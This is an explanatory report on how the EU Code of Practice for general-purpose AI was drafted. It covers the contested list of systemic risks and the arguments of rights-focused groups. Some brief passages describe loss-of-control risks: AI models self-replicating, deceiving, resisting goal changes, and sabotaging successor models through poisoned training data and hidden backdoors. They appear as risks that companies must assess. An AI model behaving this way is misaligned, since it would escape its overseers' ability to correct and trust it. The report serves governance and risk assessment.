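# Fundamental rights and catastrophic risk in the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

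## The AI Act's rules on powerful models and how the Code was drafted

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It explains how those companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and other participants.

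Participants disagreed about which risks the Code should name. Some wanted every signatory to be required to assess the risks of discrimination, privacy violations and sexual-abuse imagery. Others gave priority to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Part of the disagreement stems from the Act's wording.

### Which models fall under the rules

The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, separates AI models, such as language models, from the AI systems that run on them, such as chatbots or tools for sorting job applications. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The company that develops a model and places it on the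 EU market is its provider. A company that builds a system on a model, including its own, is a downstream provider.

Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a rule of thumb. Under its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. A narrow model above this threshold may not qualify, and a versatile model below it may still count as general-purpose. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation and inform downstream providers about the model, though some open-source releases are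 exempt from these last two duties.

Heavier duties apply to a much smaller class of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's rule of thumb. The Commission can change the threshold as technology advances, but it is still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

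A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption in the same notice by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The second route is designation by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, keeps a copy of the annex online, which begins with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, the computation used in training and the kinds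 of input and output. The Commission also mentions the number of users, how easily the model scales and what tools it can access. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations can therefore enter the class partly because many people use it.

### What their providers must do

*Article 55* adds four duties for providers in this class:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
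- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Open-source models are not exempt from these duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

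The dispute concerns the second duty, whose scope depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Under that definition, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The risk must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", so that a fault in one model can appear in the many products built on it.

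These words can be read in two ways. If the opening phrase takes priority, a risk is systemic only when it comes from abilities that the most advanced models have and weaker ones lack, and harm to fundamental rights counts only when it arises that way. If the list of harms takes priority, large-scale damage to fundamental rights is systemic when a model in the top class causes it, even if a weaker model could do similar damage. Participants in the drafting argued for each reading. The Commission can publish its own interpretation and base its enforcement on it, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one.

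The rest of Article 3 does not settle the question. It defines risk in general as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so it can cover both frequent, moderate harms and rare, enormous ones. Its definition of a serious incident, written for AI systems, lists breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights alongside deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

### What signing the Code does, and what it does not do

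The Act leaves most of the detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate these codes, and aim for them to cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The article lists "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level" among the matters to be covered, so the drafters of the Code had to name those risks.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The benefit of signing is partly convenience. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was promising signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other routes would bring.

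That certainty has limits, because the preamble of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) stated that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the sentence, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, makes the same point about the final version. Both drafts also said that where the Code contains no specific measure, providers of models with systemic risk remain responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A harm that the drafters left off the list of systemic risks could therefore still fall under Article 55, so long as it met the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

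Under Article 55, providers "may rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Only providers that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards drawn up by the EU's recognised standards bodies, get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that a regulator starts from the position that the company complies. Even then, the presumption covers only the obligations that the standard covers. Commentators often overstate the Code's legal effect. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes adherence as giving signatories "a presumption of compliance with the AI Act", which Article 55 does not support.

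The Commission's assessment of the Code did not close that gap. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), records that on 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, published their conclusion that the Code was adequate. According to MediaLaws, the Commission found that the safety and security chapter gives adequate guidance on Article 55 and accepted for the time being that the Code has no key performance indicators.

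The verdict made the Code a way to demonstrate compliance that the Commission officially accepts. It also removed a ground for the Commission to write binding common rules itself, which Article 56 allows if no code is ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Commission can still investigate a signatory and find a breach.

The original Article 56 also let the Commission take a stronger step and approve a code by implementing act, a binding legal measure that a committee of member-state experts can block. Approval would have given the code "general validity within the Union". In August 2025 Marcelin and Apraxine still described this as something the Commission might do. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed this power (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission now has to assess codes, taking "utmost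 account" of the Board's opinion, and publish the result. The amendments did not change the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk.

### The drafters and the timetable

The AI Office opened a public consultation and a call for participants on 30 July 2024, and the consultation drew 427 submissions. The first online plenary followed on 30 September, with nearly 1,000 participants according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives over 1,000 stakeholders for the whole process, while Marcelin and Apraxine give nearly 1,400 for the first round. About 1,000 is a reasonable estimate.

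The plenary split into four working groups. The AI Office picked thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from outside the Commission to lead them, choosing people for their expertise and their independence, including having no financial interests at stake. It also sought gender and geographic balance.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (computer science), Alexander Peukert (information and copyright law) | Rishi Bommasani (computer science), Céline Castets-Renard (technology law) |
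| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (AI in biomedicine) | Marta Ziosi (AI governance), Alexander Zacherl (systems design) |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (machine learning) | Daniel Privitera (AI policy), Nitarshan Rajkumar (machine learning and AI policy) |
| 4. Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake (technology policy; former member of the European Parliament) | Anka Reuel (computer science), Markus Anderljung (AI governance) |

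The first group dealt with duties that apply to general-purpose models as a whole. The other three worked on the safety and security rules for models with systemic risk. Deciding which risks to name fitted best with the second group's work.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote all of the drafts, and participants responded to them. According to MediaLaws, participants could attend and answer polls at online meetings, apply for one of ten speaking slots per meeting, send in written questions, or fill in a questionnaire. Providers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, and other participants complained about this arrangement. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, and the chairs met members of the European Parliament.

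Three drafts came out in four months. The first, published on 14 November 2024, was deliberately short on detail and listed open questions for participants, who had two weeks to respond and submitted 354 survey responses. The second draft followed on 19 December and received 336 responses. The chairs published the third on 11 March 2025 and took comments until 30 March.

The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The drafters missed that date. The third draft had met heavy criticism, and there was further consultation with providers before the final version. The Commission received and published it on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

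The chairs also set out their drafting principles, and each side of the argument about risks could cite something in them. One was alignment with EU values, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Another was proportionality, which in the first draft meant stricter measures for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm".

### Two labels for the participants

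In this report, "rights-focused" participants are those who gave priority to harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy, restrictions on free expression and the sexual exploitation of children. Examples are the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, and Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom. "Catastrophe-focused" participants are those who gave priority to harms that could kill or injure people on a large scale and to loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. One example is SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management.

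The labels describe what someone put first in this process. They do not imply that rights-focused groups dismissed the danger of engineered pandemics or that catastrophe-focused groups were indifferent to discrimination. Some participants fit both. The Future of Life Institute is best known for warning about extreme risks from AI, but it has also campaigned against deepfakes, including sexual ones. Bengio, who chaired the third working group, has warned publicly about loss of control, and he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers that risk as well as bias and privacy. Many other participants fit neither label, such as rightsholders, who had come mainly for the copyright chapter.

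## How the list of named risks changed over three drafts

The chairs and vice-chairs included two groups of risks in each draft of the Code. Every signatory had to assess the risks on the mandatory list. The second group held risks that a company could or should consider, and might then have to assess. Much of the argument over the Code was about which group a given harm belonged in.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, only discrimination moved from the mandatory list to the secondary one. In all three drafts, the mandatory list included cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, but not privacy violations, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate images (NCII). The drafters did rewrite the manipulation entry so heavily that some of what it had covered moved to the secondary list.

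The table shows each risk's status in each draft. A risk tier is a defined level of risk that a company uses to decide whether its model's risk is acceptable. A risk passes the "selection test" in the last column if the company can reasonably foresee it and it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) |
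|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Mandatory: treat as systemic, sort its sources into severity tiers | Mandatory: assess, set risk tiers | Secondary: assess if it meets the selection test, tiers optional |
| Privacy | Secondary: company may identify it as systemic | Secondary: consider it, set risk tiers if identified as systemic | Secondary: assess if it meets the selection test, tiers optional |
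| CSAM and NCII | On neither list; the chairs asked how to treat them | Secondary: consider them, set risk tiers if identified as systemic | Secondary: assess if they meet the selection test, tiers optional |
| Manipulation | Mandatory: treat as systemic, sort its sources into severity tiers | Mandatory: assess, set risk tiers | Mandatory: assess, set risk tiers (narrower definition) |
| CBRN | Mandatory: treat as systemic, sort its sources into severity tiers | Mandatory: assess, set risk tiers | Mandatory: assess, set risk tiers |
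| Cyber offence | Mandatory: treat as systemic, sort its sources into severity tiers | Mandatory: assess, set risk tiers | Mandatory: assess, set risk tiers |
| Loss of control | Mandatory: treat as systemic, sort its sources into severity tiers | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight": assess, set risk tiers | Mandatory, under its old name: assess, set risk tiers |

### Six risks and an open question

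Under the European Commission's first draft, signatories would "treat the following as systemic risks":

- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- CBRN risks, meaning scientific help with developing, acquiring or using such weapons;
- loss of control over "powerful autonomous" models;
- the automated use of models for AI research, which could speed up AI development and make it unpredictable;
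- persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale disinformation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

Most entries were a line or two long. The entry on manipulation was the broadest, with examples including election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

Below the list of six risks, the chairs wrote that signatories "may identify further systemic risks", which left the choice entirely to each company. The chairs suggested major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance, and large-scale damage to things such as critical infrastructure, environmental resources and fundamental rights.

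On paper, a company had the same duties for every risk it took on, whether discrimination or nerve gas. It had to work out how its model could lead to the harm and how likely that was. It also had to sort the model's dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, at least one of which would be intolerable without safeguards. The chairs were not sure how the tiers would work in practice and asked participants whether a standard for them was emerging.

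The chairs also asked participants what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks should come first "for addition to the main taxonomy" (their term for the list), and how the list should deal with AI-generated CSAM and NCII. No other harm had its own question. The question about additions suggests that the chairs expected the mandatory list to grow, but it got shorter in both of the following drafts.

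The first draft also described systemic risks as sudden or gradual, new or familiar, and either "low-impact high-probability" or "high-impact low-probability". A harm that was moderate, frequent and slow to build up could therefore count as systemic. The chairs dropped this neutral description in the next draft.

### Five risks and a set of criteria

Five weeks later, the chairs used the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) to answer the question about criteria. The mandatory list, now headed "Selected Systemic Risks", had five entries, one fewer than before, but only because the chairs had merged automated AI research into loss of control and renamed the combined entry "loss of human oversight".

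Discrimination stayed on the list with a fuller definition, and the drafters gave two examples of how it could happen on a large scale. Many organisations might use models in automated systems that make high-stakes decisions about people, or one model might pass its discriminatory patterns on to the many products built on it. The second example closely matches the Act's requirement that a systemic risk can spread "across the value chain". The drafters excluded lawful expression and the freedom of the arts and sciences. They also excluded deliberate misuse, so the entry covered a model that treated groups unfairly by itself, but not a person who used a model to discriminate.

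The drafters attributed discrimination to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, as distinct from its capabilities. This became a weakness in the definition when they introduced new criteria, the first of which was that a risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The criteria came in three groups:

- **From the Act's definition.** The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact, whether through the models' reach or through the kinds of harm that the Act lists.
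- **From the nature of the harm.** It has high velocity, so it can outpace defences and decision-making. It compounds or cascades through several layers of systems or society. It is irreversible or very hard to reverse. Its impact is asymmetric, so that a few people or events can cause significant harm.
- **From practice.** Major international frameworks recognise the risk. A model's provider can meaningfully assess it, with methods that exist or that someone could reasonably develop. There is established practice, in that a company, scientist or other body has already shown how to assess parts of it.

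The drafters said they had used these considerations to choose the five risks, and signatories would commit to using them as a basis for adding others. The drafters did not weight the considerations, say how many a risk had to meet, or show how they applied to each of the five.

Some risks fit the criteria better than others. An engineered pandemic fits all four descriptions of the harm: it would spread fast, cascade through society and be impossible to undo, and a handful of people could start it. Discrimination by automated hiring tools can compound, and its effects on a person's life may be hard to reverse. But it usually builds up gradually, through many ordinary decisions, so it fits velocity and asymmetry poorly.

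Rights harms meet the practical criteria better. The international frameworks the drafters listed included the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other organisations and individuals, quotes the full report's description of NCII, CSAM, biased outputs and privacy violations as "already well established" harms. By that measure, CSAM and NCII had a good claim to be on the mandatory list. The drafters put them on the secondary list without giving a specific reason.

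### What companies had to do with the secondary list

That list, "Additional risks for consideration", was longer and looser than the mandatory one. It covered failures of infrastructure and reliability, such as major accidents and "harm caused by model malfunction or bias". It also covered fundamental rights, with privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery as the examples. It ended with a catch-all for any other large-scale harm, including harm to democratic processes, economic stability, the environment and non-human welfare.

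The second draft worded the duty attached to this list in two ways. Signatories "commit to considering" these risks in the section containing the list, but they are "invited to draw from" the list in the section on identifying risks, where a company would apply it. A company that wanted to do little could point to the weaker wording. Even under the stronger wording, it only had to think about privacy or CSAM before deciding whether the risk was systemic.

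If a company identified an additional risk as systemic, however, it had to meet the same requirements as for the five risks on the mandatory list. It had to define risk tiers, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable, and match each tier with measures to reduce the risk. It also had to estimate when its future models might reach tiers not yet reached. The drafters proposed checking whether companies had defined these tiers by measuring the share of identified risks that had an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%.

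The second draft kept large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list, although later accounts sometimes date its demotion to this draft. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, report that critics attacked the draft for making it optional. Its place on the list was still not secure, because the chairs warned in their opening statement that they might not have got round to the parts they had left unchanged.

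### The AI Office's reservation

The AI Office added its own note above the list. It acknowledged that under the Act the Code should identify the systemic risks. But it argued that systemic risk is also a basic concept of the Act and has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. It said some of the criteria, and the lists themselves, "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

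The point was reasonable, because if the only list is in the Code, a company that refuses to sign can argue that the list doesn't apply to it, even though it has the same legal duties as a signatory. Moving the list to the Commission's guidelines would also have let the Commission decide what went on it, instead of the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code.

The list of systemic risks stayed in the Code itself, in both the third draft and the final text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described what the AI Office's coming guidance would probably cover. The topics included the definitions of a general-purpose model and a provider, the position of companies that modify someone else's model, and the exemption for open-source releases. They did not include a list of systemic risks, though the Commission left room for other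 topics.

### Four risks and a longer secondary list

The mandatory list in the European Commission's third draft had four entries: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The drafters moved discrimination to the secondary list (Appendix 1.2), which they now presented as risks "for potential consideration". One group on that list covers risks to fundamental rights. It includes discrimination alongside risks to freedom of expression, risks to privacy and data protection, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A second group covers risks to public health, safety and security, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. A third covers risks to society as a whole, including threats to financial stability and democratic processes, and illegal, hateful or false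 content.

Risk to the environment is the first example in that third group. Environmental risks were on the secondary list in all three drafts, so the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) was wrong to write in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the third draft "altogether omitted" them. CDT could fairly have complained that no draft made them mandatory.

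The four mandatory entries also changed. The drafters widened the CBRN entry to cover accidents as well as attacks. They brought back the name "loss of control" because participants had found it clearer, and gave the entry a much longer definition that includes self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and autonomous AI research.

The entry on manipulation changed the most. In the second draft, it covered risks "to fundamental rights or democratic values", with election interference and distorted public debate as examples. In the third, it covered distorting people's behaviour, especially over the course of a conversation, in ways that lead them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made and cause significant harm on a large scale. The new examples were the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, large-scale fraud, and the exploitation of people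 because of protected characteristics (traits such as ethnicity or disability). The entry no longer mentioned elections, and "risk to democratic processes" was on the secondary list. A campaign to mislead voters might still have met the new definition, but companies no longer had a specific instruction to look for one.

Elsewhere, the text still listed "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, and companies had to consider that list when working out how each risk they assessed might arise. They therefore had to think about bias as a possible cause of, for example, harmful manipulation, even if they never assessed discrimination as a harm in its own right.

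### The test for adding a risk

Measure II.3.1 of the third draft sets out how a company decides which risks to assess. The company must select all four risks on the mandatory list, then determine whether it can reasonably foresee its model posing other systemic risks. To do this, it considers, "as appropriate", the secondary list and a set of descriptions of what systemic risks are like. It also considers other relevant information, such as the risks that similar models have shown, current research, and the views of experts and of groups likely to be affected. It "shall" also select any other systemic risks it foresees, "provided that they are specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

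Read strictly, the measure requires a company to assess a systemic risk on this secondary list, such as discrimination, if it foresees the risk and accepts that the risk comes from its model's high-impact capabilities. Critics called the list optional, and the drafters encouraged that reading when they wrote of "additional risks that providers may choose to assess". The second draft committed the same company to considering such a risk and to using the drafters' criteria as a basis for adding risks, but it did not specify when the company had to add one.

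In practice the condition probably mattered more than the "shall". In December the link to high-impact capabilities had been one consideration among several, and in March it became a requirement. The Act's definition of systemic risk already contains the same phrase, but that definition can be read in two ways, and by making the phrase a condition the drafters supported the narrower reading. The company itself judged whether a risk met the condition, but it had to record its selection in the report on each model that it sends to the AI Office, so the AI Office could see which risks it had left out.

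The drafters also changed the description of systemic risks. They kept velocity, cascading effects, difficulty of reversal and asymmetric impact, but removed the practical criteria because these "may be subject to change" and could depend on a company's circumstances. One of the removed criteria was recognition of a risk in international frameworks, which had given discrimination, privacy violations and CSAM their strongest case for inclusion.

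### What a place on the mandatory list was worth

For every risk it selected, whichever list the risk came from, a company had to write at least one scenario describing how its model could lead to the harm, analyse the risk, and set criteria for deciding whether it was acceptable. The final Code keeps the scenario requirement, as Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), a vice-chair's unofficial online copy of the text, shows.

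Measure II.1.2 of the third draft now made risk tiers compulsory only for the four mandatory risks. For each one, a company had to define measurable tiers, including at least one unacceptable tier, and make its best effort to find numerical indicators that would show when a model was getting close. The drafters gave two partial examples, stressing that these showed only the form a tier might take. For cyber offence, a model reached the unacceptable tier if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. For loss of control, it did so if it sabotaged its successors by poisoning their training data and hiding backdoors in the code that runs them.

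The drafters explained that tiers might not be appropriate for other risks, as participants had told them. Tiers suit cyberattack because a model either can or cannot do a given thing, and its successors can probably do more. Bias has no equally obvious dividing line. Even so, the draft let companies define tiers by harmful outcomes or expected harm as well as by capabilities, so a tier for discrimination was possible. CDT regarded the unacceptable tier as a red line and wanted one for fundamental rights.

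Privacy had been on the secondary list since the first draft, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) since the second. The clearest loss for all three between the second draft and the third, in March, was the guarantee of risk tiers if a company took them on. They also now had to meet the capabilities condition to be taken on at all. The joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* described the third draft as downgrading all of these risks along with fundamental rights in general, which obscures the fact that the three were already on the secondary list.

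The drafters gave two reasons for the shorter mandatory list. They had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or through other laws, naming the EU's data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They did not mention discrimination by name in their note, although it was the only entry they had removed, or say which of the two reasons applied to it.

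## The case for making rights harms mandatory

Rights-focused organisations objected to the list of systemic risks months before the drafters removed discrimination from it. CDT Europe (2024) set out the argument most fully, in comments on the first draft. It called the drafters' priorities "backwards" and thought they had looked mainly at how severe a risk was and too little at how probable it was. It argued that models already on the market were producing biased answers, sexual-abuse imagery and leaks of personal data, while there was little evidence that models made it much easier than existing tools did to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It also argued that companies would spend their limited safety budgets on whatever the Code named, so a list headed by cyberattack and CBRN risks would divert money from harms that people were already suffering.

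Part of CDT Europe's argument, which concerned the models of 2024, is out of date because current models are far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Even in 2024, a small chance of an engineered pandemic could outweigh a near-certain but moderate harm. CDT Europe asked the drafters to weigh such risks against each other openly and offered no figures of its own.

But the case for assessing discrimination holds even if weapons risks are large, because a company can assess both. The cost looks modest. In spring 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, cited an estimate that the systemic-risk rules covered only about 25 models. It added that testing, monitoring and transparency cost a small fraction of the computing cost of training one.

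### What each organisation wanted

CDT Europe asked for changes to the discrimination entry even while it was on the mandatory list. The first draft covered "large-scale illegal discrimination", and CDT Europe wanted both adjectives removed. It argued that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect small minorities, the people whom discrimination law exists to protect. It considered "illegal" too narrow because nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to AI models, and because that law leaves out some characteristics, such as socio-economic status. CDT Europe proposed covering bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, a test it took from the EU's data protection regulation.

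CDT Europe also wanted child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on the list. The most effective tools against CSAM look for copies of known images, so they do little against newly generated ones. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk for the largest platforms, where such images often spread. CDT Europe saw no reason why the models that generate the images should be treated differently. On privacy, it cited research showing that larger models memorise more of their training data and can repeat personal details from it.

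For the children's rights group 5Rights, these harms overlap. A week after the third draft came out, 5Rights Foundation (2025) launched a design code for AI and children, warning of surveillance aimed at young users, biased algorithms that decide their prospects in education and work, and deepfake tools that help people exploit them. In its *Joint letter*, 5Rights Foundation objected to the EU Code on the grounds that "not recognising risks means not mitigating them."

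Other groups came with different worries:

- **Extreme content.** The campaign network Avaaz sent the AI Office a paper on how to classify risks, which dealt with general-purpose AI spreading such content on a large scale.
- **Consumers.** BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) concentrated on transparency and the list of risks. BEUC, an umbrella group for European consumer organisations, thanked the chairs for their openness but thought the Act left them "ample margin" to protect consumers better.
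- **Synthetic media.** WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, wanted people to be able to trace AI-generated content back to the model that made it. The Act requires companies that offer deepfake tools to be transparent about their output, and WITNESS argued that they would struggle to comply unless the makers of the underlying models shared the responsibility.

The Commission has since dealt with the labelling of AI-generated content in a separate code, and has been consulting experts on it since November 2025. WITNESS has also taken part in that work.

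The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, made the broadest request. In its comments on the first draft, it asked the drafters to name "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk. It repeated the request for the second draft and counted 30 uses in that draft of phrases like "are encouraged". By the third draft, CAIDP was calling optional assessment of rights risks "UNACCEPTABLE" and contrary to Article 56(4) of the Act. Under that paragraph, the AI Office should aim for codes that take account of all interested parties, including the people affected. It doesn't mention particular risks, so it supports the complaint only loosely. CAIDP's category would also be hard to test a model for, because it covers everything from wrongful arrest to censorship. CDT Europe's narrower entries would have been easier to use.

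Concern for free expression complicated the common position. ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, signed the March 2025 joint letter asking for more rights harms on the list, but a longer list could itself threaten speech. Before the first draft appeared, Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, warned that vague duties on systemic risk encourage companies to remove lawful but controversial material, because removal is the safest way to avoid a fine. CDT Europe shared this worry, noting that every political campaign tries to persuade people and that a crude filter for sexual images could block sex education. It still wanted CSAM and NCII on the list, with tighter definitions and an explicit instruction to protect free expression.

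### How an omission carried through

Under the third draft, a company decided early on which risks to assess, and the later safeguards depended on that decision. Suppose that recruitment firms use a model to screen job applications, and the model marks down applicants from some ethnic groups. Its provider considers discrimination, as the secondary list suggests, and concludes that the bias doesn't come from the model's high-impact capabilities. Several things follow:

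1. The provider writes no scenario for how the model could cause discrimination, and doesn't analyse the risk.
2. It sets no criterion for how much bias is acceptable, and no tier at which the bias would be unacceptable.
3. It therefore has no defined point at which bias would make it hold the model back.
4. Outside assessors examine the risks that the provider selected. As CDT noted, nothing in the draft told them to look for risks that the provider had wrongly left out.
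5. The recruitment firms learn nothing about the bias from this process.

If the provider had selected discrimination as a risk, its own analysis and the outside assessment would both have covered the bias, though the unacceptable tier would still have been optional.

CDT also pointed to a mismatch between the Code and the Act's rules on serious incidents. The Act counts breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, so a provider might have to report such a breach even though the Code had never required it to look for the risk of one beforehand.

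Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, applied the argument to R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two of the three were taking part in the drafting, and Caroli had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer. According to DeepSeek's statements, R1's training had used too little computation for the Act to presume systemic risk, but the Commission could still have designated it as a systemic-risk model, partly because of its number of users. Testers had reported harmful bias in R1, and several European data protection authorities were investigating it. The three wrote that if the Commission designated R1 and DeepSeek signed the Code, the company would not have to address the bias.

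That slightly overstates the case, since the draft's selection test would still have applied, but DeepSeek itself would have judged whether bias met it. The example also shows an oddity in the draft. A model could enter the stricter class because of its reach, but beyond the four mandatory risks, its provider would have to look only for risks specific to the model's capabilities.

The rights-focused groups disagreed about whether risk tiers were worth having. CDT valued the unacceptable tier because it forced a company to say in advance when it would not release a model. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose president, Catelijne Muller, presented its views to the working groups, opposes the tiers. Its *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) argues that no systemic risk is acceptable, and that a scale with an unacceptable tier at the top implies that the lower tiers are fine. It also objects to commercial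 companies setting the scale. The objection to companies setting the scale is stronger than the objection to accepting any systemic risk. Taken literally, the latter could keep most of the top models off the market, and the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to remove them altogether. As a more practical fallback, ALLAI proposes that a company that releases a model despite a systemic risk should show what public benefit justifies the release.

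### The joint letter of March 2025

In the last week of March 2025, sixteen signatories sent *Civil society's urgent warning* to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Eleven were organisations: 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz, ARTICLE 19, CDT Europe, Digihumanism, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Writers' Council, Pour Demain, the Stewardship AI Lab and The Future Society. Five were individuals: Marta Bieńkiewicz, Piotr Brzyski, Karine Caunes, Chiara Gallese and David Evan Harris. Pour Demain and The Future Society work largely on AI safety, so support for the letter extended beyond rights-focused groups. BEUC, CAIDP and WITNESS didn't sign it but made similar complaints in their own papers.

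The signatories asked the Commission to make sure that the final Code included fundamental rights, CSAM and NCII in its list of systemic risks. They feared that the chairs were under heavy pressure to weaken the text so that more companies would sign, and wrote that "There has to be a limit to compromise." If the third draft stood, they expected six consequences:

1. Companies would pick risks from an optional list, where earlier they would have had to investigate their models and discover the risks.
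2. The job of assessing rights risks would pass to downstream providers.
3. Independent assessors would be limited to the risks that companies had identified.
4. Companies could argue that they need not tell downstream providers about risks they had not selected.
5. The Code would be a poor model for technical standards, because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information.
6. The EU would move away from the international consensus on the risks of general-purpose AI.

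The third prediction was the safest, because it only described the draft's rule on outside assessment. The first was too strong, because the secondary list was not entirely optional and the second draft had not required a full investigation of rights risks either.

The second and fourth points also had support from outside the rights groups. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, which also took part in the working groups, noted that companies had to send their risk-management documents only to the AI Office. Businesses building on a model would therefore not see how its provider had made its decisions, and the institute thought this uncertainty might put some of them off using the model. It also saw a contradiction between the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and a Code that "prioritises existential risks".

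The fifth prediction mattered because a company that follows a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity that the Code can't give. CDT added that the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if a standard does too little for fundamental rights, and found it "perplexing" that the same gap should be acceptable in the Code.

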